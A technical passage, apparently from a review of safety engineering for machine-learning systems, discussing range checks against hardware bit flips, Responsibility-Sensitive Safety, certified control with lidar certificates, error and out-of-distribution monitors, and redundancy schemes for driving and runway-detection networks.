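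Clamping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one, so if the limit is 8 m/s², a braking request of 60 m/s² becomes 8. The result is right if the network detected a pedestrian and got only the strength of braking wrong. But an impossible value may be unrelated to anything on the road, and full braking on a clear motorway could cause the lorry behind to hit the vehicle. Clamping also hides the error, because 60 m/s² is obviously wrong but later components cannot distinguish the clamped value from an ordinary emergency stop. Similarly, a request for −60 m/s² would become zero, which looks like a normal decision not to brake. Designers who clamp a value should therefore send a warning with it.

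Safety control can also hold the last good value for a short time. If the vehicle was already braking at 6 m/s², holding that request for another 50 milliseconds does little harm. Holding a request of zero is riskier, because a pedestrian may step out. If the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead and the stopping distance is 25 metres, the vehicle can hold "no braking" for 0.75 seconds at most. A held distance becomes outdated, so safety control should reduce it by one metre per frame instead of repeating it.

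Another option is to substitute a conservative value, but which value is conservative depends on the hazard. Assuming an obstacle 25 metres ahead protects a pedestrian but endangers the driver behind. Slowing down moderately is often better, because it shortens the stopping distance without surprising anyone.

Handing over to a backup, as in Simplex, removes the faulty component from control. This fails if the backup uses the same wrong distance or needs more room than the vehicle has left. A human driver is a poor backup for sudden errors because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, people's attention declines when they supervise a system for a long time.

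Designers can combine these reactions. The vehicle might hold a value for two frames, then slow down, and switch to the backup if no valid output arrives.

### Range checks inside the network

Engineers face the same choice between clamping and discarding when they check values inside the network. These checks deal mainly with hardware faults. Radiation or heat can flip a bit in a processor or memory, and the effect depends on which bit flips. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit number format, where flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping a bit in the fraction changes a number by at most half its size.

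Neural networks usually tolerate small errors because each result depends on thousands of values. Very large errors tend to spread through the following layers and change the result. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a tool that uses this difference by turning large errors into small ones.

Before deployment, the developers run the network on about 20% of its training data and record the smallest and largest values in each activation layer (which determines how strongly neurons respond). Ranger then inserts a clamp after each of these layers and applies the same limits to some of the operations that follow, such as pooling, which typically keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.

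Chen and colleagues explain the extra clamps with an example in which values never exceed 10 in one activation layer and 1,000 in the next. A fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026. A clamp at the next activation layer would reduce this only to 1,000, and by then the error might have spread to many values. Ranger clamps the pooling result to 10 immediately, and the network can probably tolerate a 10 in place of a 2. Clamping is less dangerous here than at the output, where a single wrong number controls the brakes.

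Chen and colleagues flipped random bits in eight networks and counted how often this silently changed the result. Ranger's clamps reduced the share of injected faults that did so from 14.92% to 0.44% in six image classifiers, and from 23.76% to 2.49% in two networks that steer a car. One fault changed the steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. The clamps did not reduce accuracy when there was no fault, and they added 0.53% to the computation on average.

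Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed the idea into part of a safety case. They call it activation range supervision and calculate the remaining risk from faults of type i as

Risk = Σ P_failure(i) · [(1 − P_detection(i)) + (1 − P_mitigation(i))] · Severity(i)

The monitor cannot change how often the hardware fails, so the safety case has to show that the monitor detects and corrects faults and that the remaining errors are not especially severe. If detection and correction each work in 99% of cases, about 2% of the original risk remains.

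To test detection, Geissler and colleagues flipped single bits in three image classifiers. About 99% or more of the faults that silently changed a result also pushed a value out of range somewhere in the network. They also compared two corrections, clamping out-of-range values and setting them to zero. Zeroing worked much better when the fault was in the network's stored weights, reducing the share of silently changed results to about 1% or less, even with ten faults at once.

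Chen and colleagues rejected zeroing because it spoiled the results for three of the five images they tried. Geissler and colleagues first confirmed that fault-free test images never crossed their limits, so zeroing could not damage the results for those images. Whether zeroing is the better reaction therefore depends on how well the limits fit the data.

The severity test used traffic-camera images. When a fault hit a temporary value in the unprotected network, the most frequent dangerous confusion was between a pedestrian and the background. Setting abnormally large values to zero prevented more than 91% of these confusions. A pedestrian missed because of a bit flip looks the same in the output as one the network never learned to recognise, but the bit flip usually leaves an abnormally large value inside the network that a simple check can find.

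Later work has narrowed these results. Chen and colleagues assumed one flipped bit per run in most tests and up to five independent flips in others. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed graphics processors to a neutron beam and found that one particle can corrupt many values at once. The object detector YOLOv3 made 8.66 times as many detection errors as expected from tests with single bit flips. One pattern they simulated sets results in 32 parallel calculations to zero. Zero is within the permitted range of most activation layers, so a range check would not detect the error.

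Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) found in *Global Clipper* that the existing range limits were inadequate for object detectors based on transformers, a newer type of network in which every part of an image can influence every other part. A single bit flip could create ghost objects or erase real ones. Adding limits to more layers reduced faulty detections to nearly 0% for faults in temporary values and to below about 3% for faults in weights. One of the two transformer models needed a mixture of clamping and zeroing.

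Whether Ranger can catch a wrong value also depends on the number format. Networks on small onboard computers often use 8-bit numbers. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with these, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in 91% of the activation layers in the 8-bit networks it covers, Ranger's limits are the same as those of the number format, so almost no wrong value is out of range.

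*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) checks how values are distributed in a few layers, not only their extremes, and detects up to about 98% of silent errors caused by memory and input faults. Ko and colleagues use the memory's spare parity bits to record each value's range. If an error moves a value into another range, their method replaces it with a typical value from the original range. It deliberately ignores errors within a range. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) uses checksums on the calculations, which still miss some faults, including ones that produce "not a number". *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) trains language models on simulated faulty hardware so that they learn to tolerate it.

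None of these methods deals with a network that works as built and gives the wrong answer. In the tests of Ranger, one classifier, VGG16, got about 35% of unseen images wrong with no fault present, but its values exceeded the limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases. Nearly all of its mistakes therefore occurred with every value in range.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A check can limit an AI's actions without information about why the network chose them. The best-known set of such limits for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accept that no car can rule out every accident, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it. Their rules aim to ensure that an automated car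 never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

For a car that follows another in the same lane, RSS defines a minimum distance:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

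Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and can accelerate at 3 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it reacts and 28.9 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the minimum distance between them is 14.3 metres. A stationary obstacle has no stopping distance to subtract, so the minimum rises to 39.3 metres. If the obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the car can therefore travel only 0.7 metres before it must respond.

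A few lines of conventional code can calculate this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars that obey the rule along their lane do not collide, within the model's assumptions about motion and braking.

The proof covers the planned action, but like the Simplex check, it relies on the perceived scene. If the network places the obstacle at 60 metres instead of 40, the check calculates 20 metres to spare and lets the vehicle drive on. Jackson and colleagues note that RSS systems use the car's full perception system, which makes them unlikely to be verifiable as a whole.

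Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem. They want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough to support a target of one fatality in a billion hours. Two independent subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 30,000 would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This calculation depends on the independence that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues warn against assuming. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, lists an extension that accounts for uncertain perception, but this extension itself uses machine learning.

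### Missed objects

Most of the stronger checks, like a range check, do not catch the network's failure to detect the pedestrian behind the cardboard. The network's output does not change between frames, because it missed the pedestrian in the previous frame too. An empty road is also physically plausible, and driving on is the right action there.

Conventional checks are better at catching phantom objects than missed ones because the AI reports a position, size and speed for a phantom, and a check can compare each of these with physics or with another sensor. The AI reports nothing for a pedestrian it misses, so of the six checks only the comparison with another sensor can reveal the omission.

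Jackson and colleagues considered the obvious remedy, a simple monitor with its own lidar, and concluded that it would need three properties that are hard to combine. It should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of normal conditions. These requirements conflict in snow. A monitor that brakes only when a tenth of the lidar points are too close may miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer points, but one with a lower threshold may stop for snowflakes on an empty road. An algorithm that separates snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it would make the monitor too complex to verify easily.

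### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose requiring the AI to prove that the road is clear. In their approach, called certified control, the main controller sends the monitor a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action, and the monitor checks whether they are sufficient. The main controller may use any algorithm to select the readings, including a neural network, because checking evidence is much easier than finding it. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but cannot invent them.

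In the main example, the controller must show that no obstacle lies within the stopping distance before it can drive on. It removes the lidar points that it attributes to snow and submits the rest, arranged in rows, to the monitor, which checks three properties.

- Distance: every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- Spread: the points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
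- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

A laser pulse that returns from 30 metres away has travelled through 30 metres of free space. If such pulses cover the lane with gaps of at most 20 centimetres in each direction, no object wider and taller than 20 centimetres can be within the stopping distance, because at least one pulse would have hit it.

The certificate lets the monitor catch the network's mistake without having to recognise a pedestrian itself. Suppose the network still fails to recognise the person behind the cardboard when they come within the stopping distance. If the controller includes the laser reflections from the cardboard in the certificate, the distance check fails. If it leaves them out, the certificate has a gap where the person is standing, and the density check fails.

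Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor correctly accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then used thin plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it mistook the cables for snow. The monitor rejected the resulting certificates because of the gaps.

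The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that a slightly revised version of the monitor's code meets its specification. They also used an automated prover to check the geometric argument for rows of up to 100 points. The trusted base is much smaller than a perception network, although it still includes the sensors and brakes. The lidar tests did not include the signatures, but in a separate test, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

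The mechanism worked with a few props in the tests, but no rate of false alarms is given, so it is unclear how often a full-size car would stop needlessly in real snow. The guarantee also covers only the size and shape of objects. A paper bag can block the same points as a falling rock, and the monitor would stop the car for both. A tall but very thin pole can fit between the points undetected.

The gaps also grow with distance. The scanner on the model car has rows two degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 90 centimetres at 25 metres, the braking vehicle's stopping distance. A person lying on the road could fit between two rows. A scanner with more rows would have smaller gaps, but the designers would have to choose the scanner based on the smallest person they want to protect.

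A certificate also describes only the present moment. It can show that the lane is free, but not that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. A fault in the controller can produce a poor certificate when the road is clear, and the vehicle then brakes unnecessarily. Jackson and colleagues accept such unnecessary interventions but admit that they are a problem where intervening is itself risky.

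They also tried the approach on lane markings. The controller submits a camera image with the lines it has detected, and the monitor checks whether the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several wrong detections. Openpilot corrected all of them on its own within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected correct lines when they were faded or hidden behind other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, during which the braking vehicle would travel 3.6 metres.

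Jackson and colleagues consider this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one, because a line on the road marks a lane only by convention, while a laser reflection is physical evidence of free space. In another test they raised one of two tape lines off the floor. The lines looked normal from the camera's position, and the monitor rejected them only because the certificate also included lidar points, which showed that one line was not on the ground. The monitor relied on the controller's calculation of where the ground was, so that calculation had to become part of the trusted base.

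Some AI systems may not be able to provide certificates. Certified control assumes that designers can specify what evidence would justify an action. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands outputs no intermediate result, such as an obstacle distance or a lane line, for the monitor to check.

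## Whether AI-side monitors and duplicate models catch the errors that matter

A supervision component can monitor a network that outputs only steering and braking commands, because it can also examine the input image and the network's internal values. From these it calculates a score that should separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones. The score's usefulness depends on whether it identifies the errors that could injure someone.

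### How the scores work

The cheapest score is the network's own confidence. Suppose the braking network assigns the area ahead to one of three classes: "empty road", "pedestrian" or "vehicle". Its last layer produces a number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The monitor uses the largest share as the confidence and raises an alarm if it is below a set limit. If the numbers are 4 for an empty road, 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for a vehicle, the shares are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so a monitor with a limit of 90% accepts "empty road".

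The softmax shares always add up to one, so even when an object belongs to none of the classes, the shares are still divided among them, and one class may receive nearly everything. The shares also depend only on the differences between the numbers they are computed from, so 14, 11 and 10 give the same confidence as 4, 1 and 0. A variant called the energy score uses ln Σ e^(z_j), which is 14.1 for the first set and 4.1 for the second, so it keeps information about the overall level of the numbers that softmax discards.

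Another type of score measures how far an image is from the training data. Comparing pixels would not work well, since moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them. The monitor compares features instead, which are the values in one of the network's last layers. Developers run the training images through the network and record the average feature vector μ_k of each class k. They also calculate a covariance matrix C, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features h, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

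D = min_k √[(h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k)]

The matrix expresses the distance in units of normal variation. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image that differs from the average by 5 in only the first feature has a distance of 5, which is very unusual. If it differs by 5 in only the second feature, the distance is 1, which is ordinary.

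Developers can also train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. If M networks give the probabilities p_1 to p_M for a pedestrian, with an average of p̄, a simple measure is the standard deviation

U = √[(1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²]

If five networks output 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, U is about 0.32, which is a clear warning. If all five output 0.5, U is zero even though the outputs don't indicate whether a pedestrian is there, so it makes sense to check the average as well. Five networks need about five times the computation of one.

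All of these scores can miss the pedestrian behind the cardboard. If the network processes the cardboard as road surface, its confidence in "empty road" is high and its features are close to those of ordinary empty roads. Other networks trained on similar images will probably give the same output.

### Thresholds and false alarms

The developers have to choose the score threshold that triggers an alarm. If the network is wrong in one frame out of 1,000, then 100,000 frames, or 83 minutes of driving, will include 100 wrong predictions and 99,900 correct ones. The figures below are invented, but most monitors involve a similar trade-off.

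| Threshold | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about raising alarms | 60 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 (1%) | 6% |
| Quick to raise alarms | 90 of 100 | 9,990 of 99,900 (10%) | 0.9% |

Moving the monitor's alarm threshold trades missed errors against false alarms, and only a better error score reduces both. Most alarms are false whether the threshold is high or low, because correct predictions far outnumber errors. Improving the network increases the share of alarms that are false, since there are fewer errors left to find.

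At 20 frames a second, the monitor checks 1,200 frames a minute, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces 12 false alarms a minute. A vehicle that braked for each of them would be unusable, so designers filter the alarms over several frames. In the next table, the monitor flags 1% of correct frames and 70% of the frames during a real failure, and each frame is independent of the others.

| The system reacts after | Average time between false alarms | Average number of frames before it reacts to a real failure |
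|---|---|---|
| One flagged frame | 5 seconds | 1.4 |
| Two flagged frames out of three | About 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| Three flagged frames in a row | About 14 hours | 6.4 |

The vehicle travels one metre further for each frame that braking is delayed. Requiring three flags in a row therefore adds about five metres compared with reacting to a single flag, but the vehicle then almost never reacts without cause.

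Video frames are not independent, because a shadow that confuses the monitor in one frame is usually still there 50 milliseconds later. If false alarms come in bursts of ten frames, a 1% rate produces about 1.2 bursts a minute, and each burst passes even the strictest filter in the table. The vehicle would then react to a false alarm more than once a minute instead of once in 14 hours. Developers need to measure false alarms on continuous recordings, because separate images can't show bursts.

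### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

The danger comes from a network's wrong predictions, and the inputs that cause them are not the same set as the out-of-distribution inputs that many monitors look for. These monitors assume that a network does well on images like its training data and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject any input outside a particular network's "model scope", the set of inputs that network gets right.

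A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. In a paper by Guérin and colleagues, one network classified 94% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and still got 80% right after the researchers had brightened the images noticeably. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs would probably accept the 6% of original photographs that the network got wrong, because they resemble the training data.

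Guérin and colleagues asked how safe a network would be with a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They could simulate one because they knew which set each image came from. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and tested two networks on every pair, which gave 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar sets contained new kinds of object, images with altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, or images deliberately changed to mislead the network.

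The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases with new kinds of object. It did worse on the altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

A perfect detector of new objects, which flags every image of one and no other images, would probably miss a larger share of the network's errors on the road than in such tests, because unfamiliar scenes are rarer on the road. For example, a test might contain 10,000 ordinary images, of which the network misclassifies 630, and 10,000 images of new objects, all of which it misclassifies because it has no class for them. The detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 images of new objects, it catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

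Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including ones based on softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching wrong predictions or on finding unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which records the range of each feature in the training data and flags anything outside it, caught the largest share of wrong predictions. It did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images, so a developer who relied on published out-of-distribution results could easily have overlooked it.

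Guérin and colleagues improved a monitor slightly, with almost no extra work, by leaving out the training images that the network itself had misclassified. Developers normally fit the monitor to all the training images, including these mistakes, which for one network numbered 127 out of 50,000. Without them, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of the errors on average instead of 75%. About a third of its alarms were false either way, in tests where errors were far more common than they should be in a vehicle.

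For monitors that need a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the one that best balanced missed errors against false alarms. A developer has to set the threshold before the vehicle meets the errors the monitor is supposed to catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to choose the threshold, also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of where the images came from.

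### Three monitors on a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario and colleagues tested these ideas on aircraft landings. They trained a small network to find the runway in 6,410 synthetic images from 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted a prediction as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the runway's true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By this strict measure, the network was wrong on about 20% of the test images.

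Each monitor had a different target.

- The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted landing approach, for example a roll angle of at most 10 degrees. It contained only fixed rules.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measured the brightness, saturation, edges and amount of detail in each image, and rejected images with extreme values.
- The model-scope monitor recorded the range of feature values during correct detections and rejected values outside that range. It is a relative of Outside-the-Box.

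Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected the network's correct output on about 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The published rates allow a harder test, comparing each monitor with one that rejects images at random. Random rejection would remove the same share of wrong predictions as of correct ones, so a useful monitor must reject a clearly larger share of the wrong ones.

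| Monitor | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

On these ordinary test images, the out-of-distribution monitor detected errors hardly better than chance. Only the model-scope monitor, which used the network's own features, did much better. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the network was still wrong on about 18%, compared with 20% before any images were rejected. The monitors' gains nearly add up, which is why Dario and colleagues regard them as complementary, but the gains of three monitors that rejected images at random would add up in much the same way.

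The results changed when Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, noise or excess brightness to the images. In the thickest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 96% of the wrong predictions but also 94% of the correct ones, so it was detecting the fog rather than the errors. Rejecting nearly everything may be the right policy for an aircraft that is not supposed to land in fog, and Dario and colleagues find it acceptable because such conditions are rare. But with a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images and the monitor caught only about one in six of these errors.

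The model-scope monitor did badly on noisy images, which the out-of-distribution monitor handled well. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the model-scope monitor caught about 6% of those errors. Noise disturbs the features this monitor relies on, so Dario and colleagues recommend rejecting damaged images before they reach it.

They chose simple monitors to illustrate a framework, and better ones may exist. They also judged each image separately, whereas an aircraft receives many images during its approach and could ignore scattered rejections, although fog and blur last longer. The tests do not show how many of the network's errors were large enough to endanger a landing, because a slightly misplaced box and a completely missed runway each count as one error. Dario and colleagues report that *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*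 (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists the effect of monitors on the safety of the whole system as an open question.

Unfamiliar inputs should be easier to detect when a network receives only a few numbers. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, include out-of-distribution detection among the run-time measures for a network that estimates an electric motor's rotor position. This network receives only four values, which the controller computes from the motor's currents and voltages.

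### When the main model improves

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show that the share of hazards a monitor stops depends on which hazards the network creates. If a developer measures a monitor once and finds that it prevents three quarters of crashes, it is therefore unsafe to keep using that figure as the network improves.

Suppose a network causes 100 dangerous situations over a given distance, and the monitor prevents a crash in 90 of them. More training then removes 80 of those 90 situations. The network is five times safer on its own, but the monitor's success rate has fallen from 90% to 50% and the vehicle still crashes 10 times. If the training also adds two situations that the monitor cannot handle, the vehicle crashes 12 times and is more dangerous than before, even though the network has improved.

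Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA, using a neural network that controlled the car directly from its sensor data. They saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The monitor was conventional and used lidar and emergency braking, so the result is not specific to AI-side monitors.

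Every drive was first recorded without the monitor, then repeated with it, and emergency braking was allowed only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise a false alarm earlier in the drive could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation by luck. The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, version 2 → 5 | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
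|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice the pedestrians and vehicles | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, version 5 of the network crashed less often than version 2 when driving alone, but more often when paired with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, version 5 caused 26% fewer crashes alone and had 18% more with the monitor. A developer who measured the monitor's success rate with version 2 and assumed the same rate for version 5 would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

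Without the monitor, these cars crashed every few kilometres. The experiment was also set up so that the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. Training still helped overall, since the complete car crashed about half as often in normal traffic with version 5 as with version 1. Terrosi and colleagues say the experiment proves that the effect can occur, but they do not claim that it is common. That proof is enough to rule out a safety argument that relies on the monitor's success rate staying constant. They conclude that developers must test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

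Retraining also causes problems for AI-side monitors, because many of them depend on the network's features. Retraining changes these features, so the averages and covariance matrix behind a Mahalanobis distance no longer fit. Developers must recalculate them, choose a new threshold and measure the misses again.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have used duplicates to catch software errors since well before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and a voter accepts the majority result. The method assumes that programs developed independently fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

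Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems. The individual versions were extremely reliable. But *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent failures did not hold for this problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics had misdescribed what Knight and Leveson did.

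Independent teams can fail together without copying from each other, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee described this mathematically in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x. The probability that two independently developed versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

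The joint failure rate is the product of the two failure rates plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Unless every input is equally difficult, this variance is greater than zero, and joint failures are more common than the product alone.

The reasoning about the camera and radar in heavy rain also applies to neural networks. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 is carrying something large, and each newly trained network misses half of these people but only one in 200 of the others. Each network then misses about one pedestrian in 100, two networks both miss about one in 400, and three networks all miss about one in 800. The third network helps little because the pedestrians that two networks have missed are nearly all carrying something large.

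Developers cannot easily confirm by testing that two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. If two programs must fail together less than once in ten million hours, checking this takes as long as testing a single program to that standard.

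N-version programming was mostly confined to safety-critical systems because writing several versions of a program was so expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with them again. However, the versions still have to differ on the difficult inputs.

### One network and altered images

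Training several good networks is also expensive. In *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, Caro, Brando and Abella of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center propose a cheaper form of redundancy, which runs the same network two or three times and changes the image slightly each time.

Conventional redundancy compares results bit by bit and treats any mismatch as an error. With altered images, this would flag correct results, because the network might put a pedestrian's box two pixels further left or give a slightly different confidence. Caro, Brando and Abella therefore compare what the results mean and allow for some variation between correct answers.

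The tool published in Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) works with the object detector YOLOv4. With triple redundancy, it might process the original image, a mirrored copy and a copy shifted five pixels to the right. It then reverses the mirroring and the shift in the results so that the boxes line up, and merges the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum.

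The choice of merging rule can decide whether the vehicle brakes. Suppose the network reports an object only if its confidence is at least 0.5, and a pedestrian scores 0.42 in the original image, 0.56 in the mirrored one and 0.47 in the shifted one. In a simplified version of the three rules, voting rejects the pedestrian by two to one, and averaging gives 0.48, also too low. Taking the maximum gives 0.56, so the vehicle brakes, but it would also brake for a phantom object with the same scores.

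Altering the images also helps detect some hardware faults. If a fault damages the same operation in identical copies, they may all produce the same wrong result, and comparing their results won't reveal the fault. Giving the copies different versions of the image makes the same fault act on different numbers, so their results are more likely to differ. The tool can test this by damaging a random operation in one copy or in all copies at once. Developers can check the effect on two public image collections, one with people and vehicles and one with vehicles only.

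Running a network three times for extra safety takes roughly three times as much computation as running it once. The tool executes all three runs on a single graphics processor, but Barcelona Supercomputing Center says that maximum performance requires three parallel computing units. If the network takes 40 milliseconds per image and the processor has no spare capacity, three runs take 120 milliseconds, and the vehicle can no longer process all 20 frames a second. Sharing a processor also exposes the runs to common-cause failure, because all three stop if the processor does.

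Researchers have looked for alternatives that need less computing power than full duplication. Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023) propose adding a smaller, less precise processor instead of duplicating the main one, and find that the remaining errors affect only a few small objects. Those errors may still matter, since a distant pedestrian also looks small. Another option is to send alternate frames to two copies of the driving software, so that each does half the work. Because the scene changes little in 50 milliseconds, a large difference between their outputs suggests a fault. The driving software must then work at half the frame rate.

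### What voting can remove

Whatever the copies have in common can make them fail together. More copies help only if the additional ones lack the weakness in question.

| Arrangement | What voting or comparison can remove | What can still defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical networks on separate processors | A random fault in one processor | Any mistake the network has learned |
| One network with altered images | Some borderline misses and some hardware faults | An object the network cannot recognise in any version of the image |
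| Different networks, same training data | Mistakes that arise by chance in training | Gaps and wrong labels in the data |
| Different networks and data, same camera | Many mistakes from gaps in one collection of data | Glare, dirt on the lens, or a power failure in the camera |
| Different networks, data and sensors | Many failures of a single sensor | Heavy rain, or a specification that never mentions people lying down |

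Altered images of the person behind the cardboard might give confidences of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02. Any merging rule that counted these as a detection would also report hundreds of false detections. A network trained on other data might recognise the person, but two networks trained on the original data could still outvote it, as in the dependability cage. The voter must also be reliable, because every prediction passes through it.

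Disagreement between networks can be useful even when a vote cannot determine which network is right. If one of three networks reports a pedestrian, the decision function can slow the vehicle and wait for more frames. This use of redundancy is closer to supervision than to voting, and it fails only when all the copies give the same wrong answer.

### The case for a partial monitor

Supporters of AI-side supervision can accept nearly all of this. If they measure how often a monitor misses the network's actual errors, they do not need to assume that the two fail independently, because the measured rate already includes any failures they share. The three runway monitors overlapped in unknown ways, but they reduced the share of images with an undetected error from 20% to about 10%, with a known rate of false alarms.

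A better example is the road-sign classifier in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, which Brando and Abella developed with Aldomà and other colleagues as part of SAFEXPLAIN. It has three networks arranged in a chain. Before each one, a second kind of network, called a meta-classifier, estimates from the image whether the next network will classify it correctly. If the estimate is above a threshold of at least 0.9, that network gives the answer. Otherwise the image moves on to the next network, which the team trained on the images that earlier meta-classifiers had rejected. If all three meta-classifiers reject the image, the system gives no answer and can take a safety measure such as slowing down.

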